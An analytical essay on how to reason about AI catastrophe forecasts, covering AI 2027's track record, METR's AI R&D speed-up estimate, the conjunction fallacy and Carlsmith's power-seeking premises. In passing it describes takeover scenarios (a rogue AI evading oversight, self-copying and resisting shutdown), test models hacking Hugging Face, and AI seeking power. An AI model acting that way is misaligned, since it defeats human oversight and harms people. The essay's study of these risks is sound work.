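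People often sum up the book as saying that extinction is the "default" outcome. Like "business as usual", the word can mean what happens if nobody changes course, or what will probably happen. The book's case is for the first. Its authors campaign for an international ban on superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought the matter settled. In symbols, if S is the event that somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods:

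P(extinction by this route) = P(S) × P(extinction given S)

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about the second factor. Someone could agree with them about it and still put the product at 10 percent, because they expect governments to stop the work or current methods to fall short. An essay on *AI 2027* from Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute, MIRI, allows "a decent chance" of having decades.

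Events since 2025 can't settle the book's claim, because nobody has built a superintelligence. If a ban succeeds, nobody will ever find out whether the claim is true. If somebody builds a superintelligence and the claim is true, the result will come too late to use. People can test the reasoning, for example by checking whether training gives weaker systems the goals their makers wanted, but they still have to argue that the result carries over to much stronger systems.

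### A reassuring baseline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything because firms and public institutions were slow to reorganise around them. They expect people to stay in control of AI throughout. They present "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prescription for how to treat it and "a prediction about the foreseeable future".

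The description of AI as an ordinary tool, the prediction that it will remain one, and the advice to treat it as one can each be right without the others. AI might be an ordinary tool today and stop being one, or treating it as an ordinary tool might be good policy even if there is some chance that it isn't. Someone persuaded by the description and the advice could easily accept the prediction without asking for separate evidence. People made the same mistake when they treated RCP8.5 as a forecast, though here the prediction is reassuring.

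The prediction is also hard to test early because it concerns how fast AI spreads through society. An impressive exam score or mathematical proof doesn't refute it. Slow uptake does little to confirm it, because in *AI 2027* the AI agents of 2025 also struggle to win widespread use, as they did in reality. The two works have a lot in common for the first year or two, and the AI Futures Project published an essay on their common ground in November 2025.

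They differ more clearly over AI research. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new tool, but an AI company can use its own invention the same week. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption by customers will hold back progress much less. Automated research is therefore the most useful early stage to measure.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, while the quantities it had predicted were changing at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed.

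| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. That seems right, since computing power mostly measures what companies spend, and the open question is what they get for it. One result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The project tracked the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. That length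 grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the project's model at the scenario's speed, but only two-thirds as fast as in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The project disclosed both results.

The forecasts have changed a good deal. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers, was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In August 2026 he and his colleagues shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would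 rather have only AIs doing its research than only the best human researchers.

They changed their minds mainly because of one estimate, that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They calculated that this put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The scenario had been more accurate than the more elaborate model they built later. They accept that the model was wrong and aren't yet sure why, but one of their new forecasts still uses it, restricted to the runs that match the new estimate. Simpler extrapolations that don't use the model give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

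### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Because speed-ups multiply, AI's share of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7, and other causes supply the remaining factor of 1.15.

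Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the doubling could be a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the factor is 1.4 instead of 2 and the 80 percent stays the same, AI's contribution drops to about 1.3, and most of the five-month lead over the scenario would probably disappear. Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out that the finding applied only to well-defined tasks.

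Even the estimate of 1.7 is easy to misread beside the scenario's own numbers. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up work on algorithms 1.9 times by the end of 2026. But better algorithms account for only about half of the story's AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power, so overall progress speeds up about 1.45 times. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, reality is ahead of the scenario, even though 1.7 is smaller than 1.9.

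A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also come to expect faster automation, nearly doubling his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. A main reason, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is how well AI does on large software tasks whose results are easy to check.

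Checking a new research idea usually takes considerable resources, and the evidence there is weaker. In its review of 2025, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives a reason why faster coding may not speed up research by nearly as much, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. If coding takes up a fraction c of the work and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

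1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes five times faster, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed. People's impressions of their own speed also can't safely replace measurement. In an earlier randomized trial by METR, which the AI Futures Project cites, experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Those tools are long out of date, but surveys of staff are still a large part of the evidence.

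Together, these results make it very likely that AI now speeds up AI research, by roughly the amount the scenario gave for late 2026. They don't show whether AI can take over deciding what to research, which the scenario's 2027 events depend on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure", so better measurements may not arrive in time to help.

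### What an accurate beginning shows about the ending

Suppose two people each give the early stages of *AI 2027* a 20 percent chance. If those stages happen, one puts the chance that a takeover would follow at 2 percent, and the other at 50 percent. By the chain rule, their probabilities for the whole sequence are 0.4 percent and 10 percent. If the early stages then happen, these estimates rise to 2 percent and 50 percent. Both people have good reason to be five times more worried than before, but they still disagree just as much about whether a takeover would follow, because they have seen no evidence on that question.

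METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates the question of whether models have crossed a capability threshold from the question of how much catastrophic risk they pose. The reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, but they agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

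Accurate early predictions can indirectly support a scenario's ending. If the authors foresaw the early stages because they understand AI unusually well, their views on the rest deserve some extra weight, but not much, because they extended trend lines to reach 2026 and had none for what an AI would want. On that question they write that "there is no consensus in the literature". Speed may also matter, because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If they are right, an early date raises the chance of a bad ending. But supporting that belief requires evidence about safety research, which measurements of speed don't provide.

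The Schwalm comparison of RCP8.5 with actual emissions had a similar gap, since fifteen years of agreement revealed very little about 2100. Emissions then levelled off and fell below the extreme path, which became less plausible with each passing year. AI progress, however, has often outrun forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model underestimated the speed-up, and in a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The same forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where they expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year and the best was 81. But the early stages of *AI 2027* have so far not become implausible in the way that RCP8.5's coal use did. A surge can also mislead, as the coal boom of the 2000s did, and one year of fast progress at one company is a short record for projecting the next year.

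### The case for studying unlikely extremes

The evidence so far does not show that an AI takeover is the expected future. Whether it is worth studying anyway is a separate question. Climate researchers have already debated the same question about extreme emissions scenarios.

Luke Kemp and ten colleagues wrote in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that the possibility of warming causing societal collapse or human extinction was "dangerously underexplored". They wanted research into how warming could kill very large numbers of people, and how it might combine with war, financial crises and other dangers. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that climate research already gave too much attention to extreme scenarios, RCP8.5 above all. Kemp and colleagues responded that catastrophic risks were neglected,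 plausible and safe to study.

Both could be right, because they were counting different things. Researchers had run a great many studies with extreme emissions, but most of those studies asked about crops, heat or sea level, not whether societies would collapse. The field could therefore have overused extreme emissions scenarios and still neglected extreme outcomes. Moderate emissions could also lead to a very bad outcome if the climate proves more sensitive, or societies more fragile, than expected. The reply from Burgess and colleagues gives a strong reason not to use RCP8.5 as the baseline in research on extreme outcomes, but a much weaker reason not to do that research.

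The philosopher Richard Chappell makes the corresponding argument for AI in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He asks people who dismiss the risk whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He argues from the modest premises that there is at least a 1 percent chance that humanity develops superintelligence within a decade, and that we can't be confident of surviving it for long. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

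The 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence is built, not the chance that it causes extinction. If the chance of extinction given superintelligence were 10 percent, the risk over the decade would be 0.1 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is still an expected loss of 8 million lives, so the argument still holds after this correction.

A commenter under the essay disputed the first premise, arguing that most decades have far less than a 1 percent chance of producing superintelligence and that current AI isn't heading towards it, so there is no reason to treat this decade as special. Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress, in which some experts take the possibility seriously, should be considered much more likely than an average one to produce superintelligence. Since that exchange in January, METR's findings have strengthened his case, because systems of the current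 kind do seem to be speeding up the research that might lead to more capable ones. Another commenter complained that a 2 percent forecast is unfalsifiable, since a decade without superintelligence would be as consistent with it as with a forecast of 0.002 percent. That is nearly true of a single forecast, but it is a reason to argue about the evidence behind the number rather than to set the number at zero.

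The first commenter's other objection is harder to dismiss. He doubted that anyone can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist, and pointed out that companies and governments already spend money on the problem. A precaution is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk enough, and we can't tell whether it will from the size of the danger alone. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment, and his essay leaves open what form precautions should take.

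Chappell's argument therefore justifies studying takeover scenarios, using them as stress tests and funding precautions that seem likely to work. It doesn't justify calling a takeover the expected outcome, or choosing between a pause and more safety research, since each has drawbacks and might create other dangers. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause followed by an international agreement, but they base this on the much stronger claim that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Someone who accepts only a 1 percent risk can't adopt their conclusion without also defending their forecast. If 2027 passes without such a system, their forecast will have failed, but Chappell's argument will be about as strong as it was before.

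## Steps that carry no number

Chappell's argument was easy to correct because he put a number on a particular step. Many arguments about AI, both alarming and reassuring, contain no such number for readers to correct.

An *unquantified step* is a link that an argument depends on, stated without a probability or a measurable threshold. Suppose a councillor wants to move a school away from a river because the old flood wall could give way, which would flood the classrooms. An engineer could replace "could give way" with a probability, such as a 1 in 50 chance of failure each winter, or with a threshold, such as failure if the river rises above four metres. Anyone could then check the river gauge to see how close the water is to that threshold.

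The councillor's argument has three kinds of unquantified step. She is worried about the children, but never mentions that the wall would have to fail during school hours to endanger them. She says the wall "could" fail, but not how likely that is. She also assumes that a failure would flood the classrooms, although the school may stand on higher ground. She may still be right to move the school, but nobody can tell from what she has said.

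### Unstated, merely possible or taken for granted

A risk formula can help find steps that an argument leaves out. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what it threatens and by how vulnerable that thing is. He applies this to the fear that AI will help somebody design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard in that case is the virus. Whether any virus could kill everyone is a question for epidemiologists, and as far as he knows, the people warning about AI have not established the answer.

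Benthall adds that if such a virus is feasible, people might design it without AI a little later, at time "t+1, for some value of *1*". He is joking, but his objection depends on how much later. AI makes little difference to the danger if it brings the virus forward by one year, but it accounts for most of the danger in our lifetimes if it brings the virus forward by a century.

A missing probability is harder to spot when a step is written with "could", because the step itself is on the page. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a powerful rogue AI could in theory evade oversight, copy itself and resist being shut down. Nothing known rules this out, but "could" covers everything from one in a million to nineteen in twenty, so two readers can accept the claim and still make very different estimates. If one reader gives each of the three steps a 90 percent chance, given the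 ones before, the chance of all three is 73 percent. If the other gives each step a 1 percent chance, it is one in a million.

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described the habit of treating a step as settled once the step before it is granted, which he called foreshortening the conditional. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, where people were already debating brain implants and unlimited lifespans. He noticed that they would begin a sentence with a possible development and end it with a consequence that seemed to need immediate attention. By the second half of the sentence, the merely possible future had become "something inevitable".

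His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. The foreshortened version omits the "if", and with it the question of how likely success is, so that anyone who doubts the research will succeed counts as already complicit in murder.

Nordmann thought climate debate was better in this respect. He wrote that when people heard the Netherlands would be submerged within decades if warming trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. Those are the right questions, but much of the research that used RCP8.5 estimated the damage from its emissions path without examining whether emissions would follow it.

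Treating an "if" as settled is a mistake in reasoning, but pointing out the mistake doesn't show that the "if" is unlikely. Another of Nordmann's examples was the proposal to change criminal law to hold intelligent machines responsible, which must have seemed remote in 2007. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people now argue about who was to blame. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, say that OpenAI was fully responsible because its models have no intentions. They may well be right, but whether a machine can be held responsible is now a practical question.

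Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics an uncontrollable AI would depend on. One paper divides the future of AI into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious, though it acknowledges a dispute over whether they ever can.

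These findings are a fair warning about the academic literature, but they cover only part of the debate. The search took place in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where Bareis and colleagues say most of the argument happens. They also read only papers about existential risk, so they can't say whether reassuring papers are any more careful.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Readers miss these steps partly because a good story makes them feel unnecessary. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, because whenever both happen, each one happens. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge the combination more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In its best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social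 justice as a student, and 85 percent chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller" as the more probable description.

A second test is closer to the arguments about AI. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. The other group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would also be suspended. Tversky and Kahneman made the same kind of comparison for a fall in oil consumption, and asked 245 students a similar question about a flood.

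| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet Union invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| Students | Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that keeps a few very high answers from dominating. In every row, the average estimate for the detailed story was higher than the one for a single part of it, and for the diplomatic break it was more than three times as high.

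Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a diplomatic break, and that high conditional probability raised people's estimates of the chance that both would happen. This would also explain Nordmann's "if and then", since the link between the two halves of the sentence feels strong and the reader forgets to ask how likely the first half is.

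Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Those given "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it higher than other students ranked "killed one of his employees". A story in which an AI kills people to avoid being switched off seems more probable for the same reason, as do the many linked events in *AI 2027*. So does a reassuring story in which AI companies slow down because their customers demand safety, although a slowdown for any reason is at least as likely.

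Perhaps the Istanbul forecasters who were asked only about diplomatic relations guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland, which was then under martial law. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. A detailed AI scenario could likewise make a catastrophe seem too likely, or remind readers of a route they had wrongly ignored.

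How people ask the question also matters. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that only 56 percent of people made the mistake when asked to bet on one description of Linda. For AI, it may help to imagine 1,000 futures and ask in how many of them a company builds a superintelligence, then in how many of those it escapes control. Nobody can count these futures, but picturing them makes it hard to claim that a superintelligence escapes in 300 if a company builds one in only 200.

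### Missing steps in alarming and reassuring arguments

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and others there earnestly believe AI "could kill all humans". He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that the number sounds scientific but isn't based on data. She also gives the deadline as 2030 at one point, but a decade from 2026 ends in 2036.

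Hubinger gave a probability only for the outcome. He gave none for companies building an AI that could kill everyone, for that AI wanting to or being told to do so, or for people failing to stop it. Suppose one person puts the chance that somebody builds such an AI within the decade at 50 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 20 percent. Another person puts the same two chances at 12.5 and 80 percent. Both arrive at 10 percent for the outcome, but if such an AI were built next year, the first person's estimate would rise to 20 percent and the second's to 80.

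It would be unfair to expect a full threat model in a social media post, but millions of people who hear the estimate will never see whatever reasoning produced it and can't tell what evidence should change it. ">10%" also has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 percent or 90 percent.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who takes the danger seriously, noticed a different gap, which is that people leave out the size of a force. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspected a bias in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". If there is pressure to build AI systems that pursue goals, people assume such systems will quickly become as goal-driven as possible. If a regulation wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they assume it is worthless. She called this a weak guess and possibly an unfair diagnosis, but the omission is easy to recognise.

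Size matters a great deal for feedback loops. Suppose an advance in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further advance r times as large, which produces another r times as large again, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the loop doubles the original advance, and with r at 0.9, it multiplies the advance by ten. With r at 1 or more, the advances keep coming until something else stops them. So showing that AI helps to improve AI is not enough to show that there will be an explosion. METR's estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast is good evidence that the loop exists, but we can't work out r from a speed-up at one company at one time.

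Grace supports her point with technologies that developed slowly despite their value. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that economic incentives have limits, but not that the incentives behind AI are weak. Companies are competing over AI much harder than anybody competed over penicillin in the 1930s.

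Hattiangadi and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They are answering a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will follow quickly. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that progress depends on many things, such as hardware, data and the design of training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. They also point out that nobody, including Chan and his co-authors, can give a precise roadmap to AGI. From this they conclude that "any rational estimate of p(doom) should be minuscule".

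The objection about bottlenecks is a good one, because the case for rapid progress does contain an unquantified step. But Hattiangadi and colleagues don't give the probability their conclusion needs, which is the probability that somebody builds AGI without a roadmap. Companies had no theory of how language models would write software when they trained the models that now do it. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that anyone who knew how to achieve AGI would have done it already, but people often know how to do something years before they finish. NASA chose its method for reaching the Moon in 1962 and landed in 1969.

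They call the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain", which is far from "minuscule". If AGI carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of AGI would have to be below 1 in 1,000 to bring the total risk below 1 in 10,000. The lack of a roadmap can't justify that much confidence. An argument against AGI this decade also does little to rule it out in the next, and they leave out catastrophes that people might cause with weaker AI.

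They are less demanding about a danger they believe in. They warn that the race to build AGI "could hasten" the tipping point for catastrophic climate change, and expect AI to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030, but they don't say how much warming this would add. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes adds roughly 0.45°C. If AI caused 3 percent of those emissions, it would add about 0.005°C per decade. A tipping point might be close enough for that to matter, but they would need to argue for it.

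### The dispute over probabilities in 2001

Demanding numbers for every step is easy, but climate researchers have argued about whether anyone can supply them. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, called the groups they fell into "equally sound" and assigned no probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, wanted the experts to assign them. IPCC (2007) summarises his side's argument that decision-makers would otherwise make up their own probabilities, without the techniques that experts use to control known biases.

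Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. Emissions depend on what people will invent, buy and vote for over a century, and there is no record of similar centuries from which to work out the odds.

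Their reply appeared on July 5, 2001. On July 20, Wigley and Raper published probabilities anyway, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. Because the IPCC had not said which scenarios were more likely, they treated 35 of them as equally likely. They combined each with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and five values for each of three other uncertainties, which took 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They found a 90 percent chance that the world would warm by 1.7°C to 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100 if governments adopted no climate policies.

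Wigley and Raper stated the assumption openly and said it needed further investigation. But equal weights are still probabilities, and these had the same weakness as RCP8.5's rank at the 90th percentile, because they depended on which scenarios modellers had happened to write. Schneider was right about what users would do, both here and later, when people took RCP8.5 for the expected future.

In principle, experts can do better than equal weights. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) drew the conclusion in their title, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, from experts' subjective judgements. Detlef van Vuuren, a co-author, led the 2026 ScenarioMIP paper, which judged the old high emissions implausible. That judgement was useful even though it was imprecise.

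In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) offered a way to choose policies using fewer probabilities. They argued that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. Official probabilities could then give false confidence, and decision-makers would tend to believe whichever ones suited their values. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with a policy instead, searching for futures in which it does badly, and only then asking how likely those futures would have to be to justify choosing a different one.

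A simple version of this uses a break-even probability. If a precaution costs C, and would prevent a fraction e of catastrophes that each cost L, it is worth paying for on average when the probability of catastrophe is greater than:

C / (e × L)

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and would prevent one in ten AI disasters of a kind that costs $20 trillion. The break-even probability is 0.5 percent a year. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and someone who thinks it is 5 percent can both support the measure without settling their disagreement. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method still requires judgement. For AI, the fraction of disasters prevented, e, is often unquantified too, so someone has to show that the measure would work.

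### Are estimates of P(doom) worth anything?

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid impact from physics. There are no past cases of AI driving a species like ours extinct, and there is no tested theory of when it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in a passage that Shendruk quotes, the pair say that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would make sense under a wide range of estimates, much as Lempert and colleagues had for the climate.

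Estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and experienced forecasters to predict threats to humanity. In nearly every group, individual answers on AI extinction ran from zero to about 75 percent. The highest group median was 4.75 percent, among specialists in existential risk. Averaging can cancel random errors but not errors that everybody shares, and nobody can check these forecasters' record on extinctions.

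Some people who give such estimates agree with much of this. According to Axios, Hinton said that anybody who estimates probabilities like his own 10 to 20 percent is "really just making a wild guess". The remaining disagreement is about what to do with a guess. Schneider's point applies here, because a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and that decision implies a view of the risk that nobody has examined. IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods* defended expert judgement in advice to policymakers for a similar reason, provided the experts openly explain how they reached it.

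Showing that an estimate is unreliable also doesn't show that the true risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.001 percent. Shendruk calls the numbers baseless and then calls extinction a distraction from the harms AI does now, but she would need at least a rough estimate of her own to support the second claim.

It is unreasonable to use a P(doom) figure in a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from crash statistics. But people can still use the figures to find where they disagree, especially when each figure is attached to a separate step, as in Carlsmith's numbered premises. If someone gives 60 percent for one step and 5 percent for another, critics can see which estimates to examine.

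Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think better numbers are possible with the right institutions. They point out that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of, and that many possible AI disasters have not been thought of yet. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups would repeat this regularly to expand the list of scenarios and improve the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters would give implausible stories little weight.

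Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. Officials describe an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, down to the street corner, the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, and ask insurers to estimate their losses. But the passage they quote covers only the losses from the bomb, not how likely it is. It shows that insurers can put a price on a stress test, which is useful, but people doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI. Extinction is a particularly awkward case because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to pay or collect on a policy.

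The 1982 experiment with forecasters in Istanbul suggests that people are most likely to overrate "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and consequences, which are the kind Carpenter and colleagues want. Separating the writers from the underwriters is only a partial safeguard if the underwriters still read the whole story. It would be better to repeat the experiment, with one group of underwriters estimating the probability of the outcome alone and another estimating that of the full scenario. If the scenario received the higher estimate, at least one group would have to revise its estimate.

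## Multiplying stages that must all occur

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by combining the probabilities of each step is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It breaks the argument into six premises that must all hold, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get about 5 percent. Some people who are more worried than Carlsmith was think the method itself made his answer too low.

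### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His premises cover the period up to 2070, and the probability he gives each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

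1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
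5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95 percent).

Carlsmith's reasons for doubt explain most of these numbers. The incentives might be weak if collections of specialised tools could do the same work without planning or understanding power. Premise 3 might be false because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing could catch many of those where it would behave badly. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expected quite a few smaller failures first, giving people a chance to react.

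Multiplying gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The running product is 52 percent after two premises, 21 percent after three and just under 14 percent after four. So in 2021 Carlsmith thought there was roughly a one-in-seven chance that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises.

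Small errors in the estimates can double the product. If Carlsmith was ten points too low on every premise, so that 65 percent should have been 75 and so on, with the last premise capped at 100, the product rises to about 13 percent. If he was ten points too high on every premise, it falls to 1.6 percent. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but one person's six estimates come from the same general outlook, so they may well all be wrong in the same direction. Carlsmith knew the result was unstable. His high-end figures gave about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between roughly 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

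### The same chain with other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers read the report and gave their own estimates. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions, to estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their results. The table gives percentages and leaves out two reviewers, one who merged several premises and another who skipped one and may have misread the last.

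| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range of ten reviewers | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65 | 10–90 | 80 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 20–90 | 90 |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40 | 0.1–80 | 58 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 10–95 | 25 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 | 0.5–95 | 5 |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 50–98 (nine answers) | 40 |
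| All premises multiplied | 5.1 | 0.00002–44 | 0.2 |
| Overall estimate | about 5 | 0.00002–65 | 1 |

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from one in five million to more than 77 percent, with a median between 2 and 3.5 percent. Nate Soares gave the highest estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he assigned premises 3 and 5 probabilities of less than 1 percent each.

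The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for those multiply to 42 percent, twice his figure. They were much less worried about the later premises. They gave premise 5 a probability of 5 percent where he gave it 40, and this difference alone makes their product eight times smaller. Their 40 percent for premise 6, compared with his 95, reduces it by more than half, but Carlsmith points out that this premise is largely a question of ethics. Forecasters have no special claim to be right about whether a world run by machines would be bad. With his figure for premise 6, their product would be 0.5 percent.

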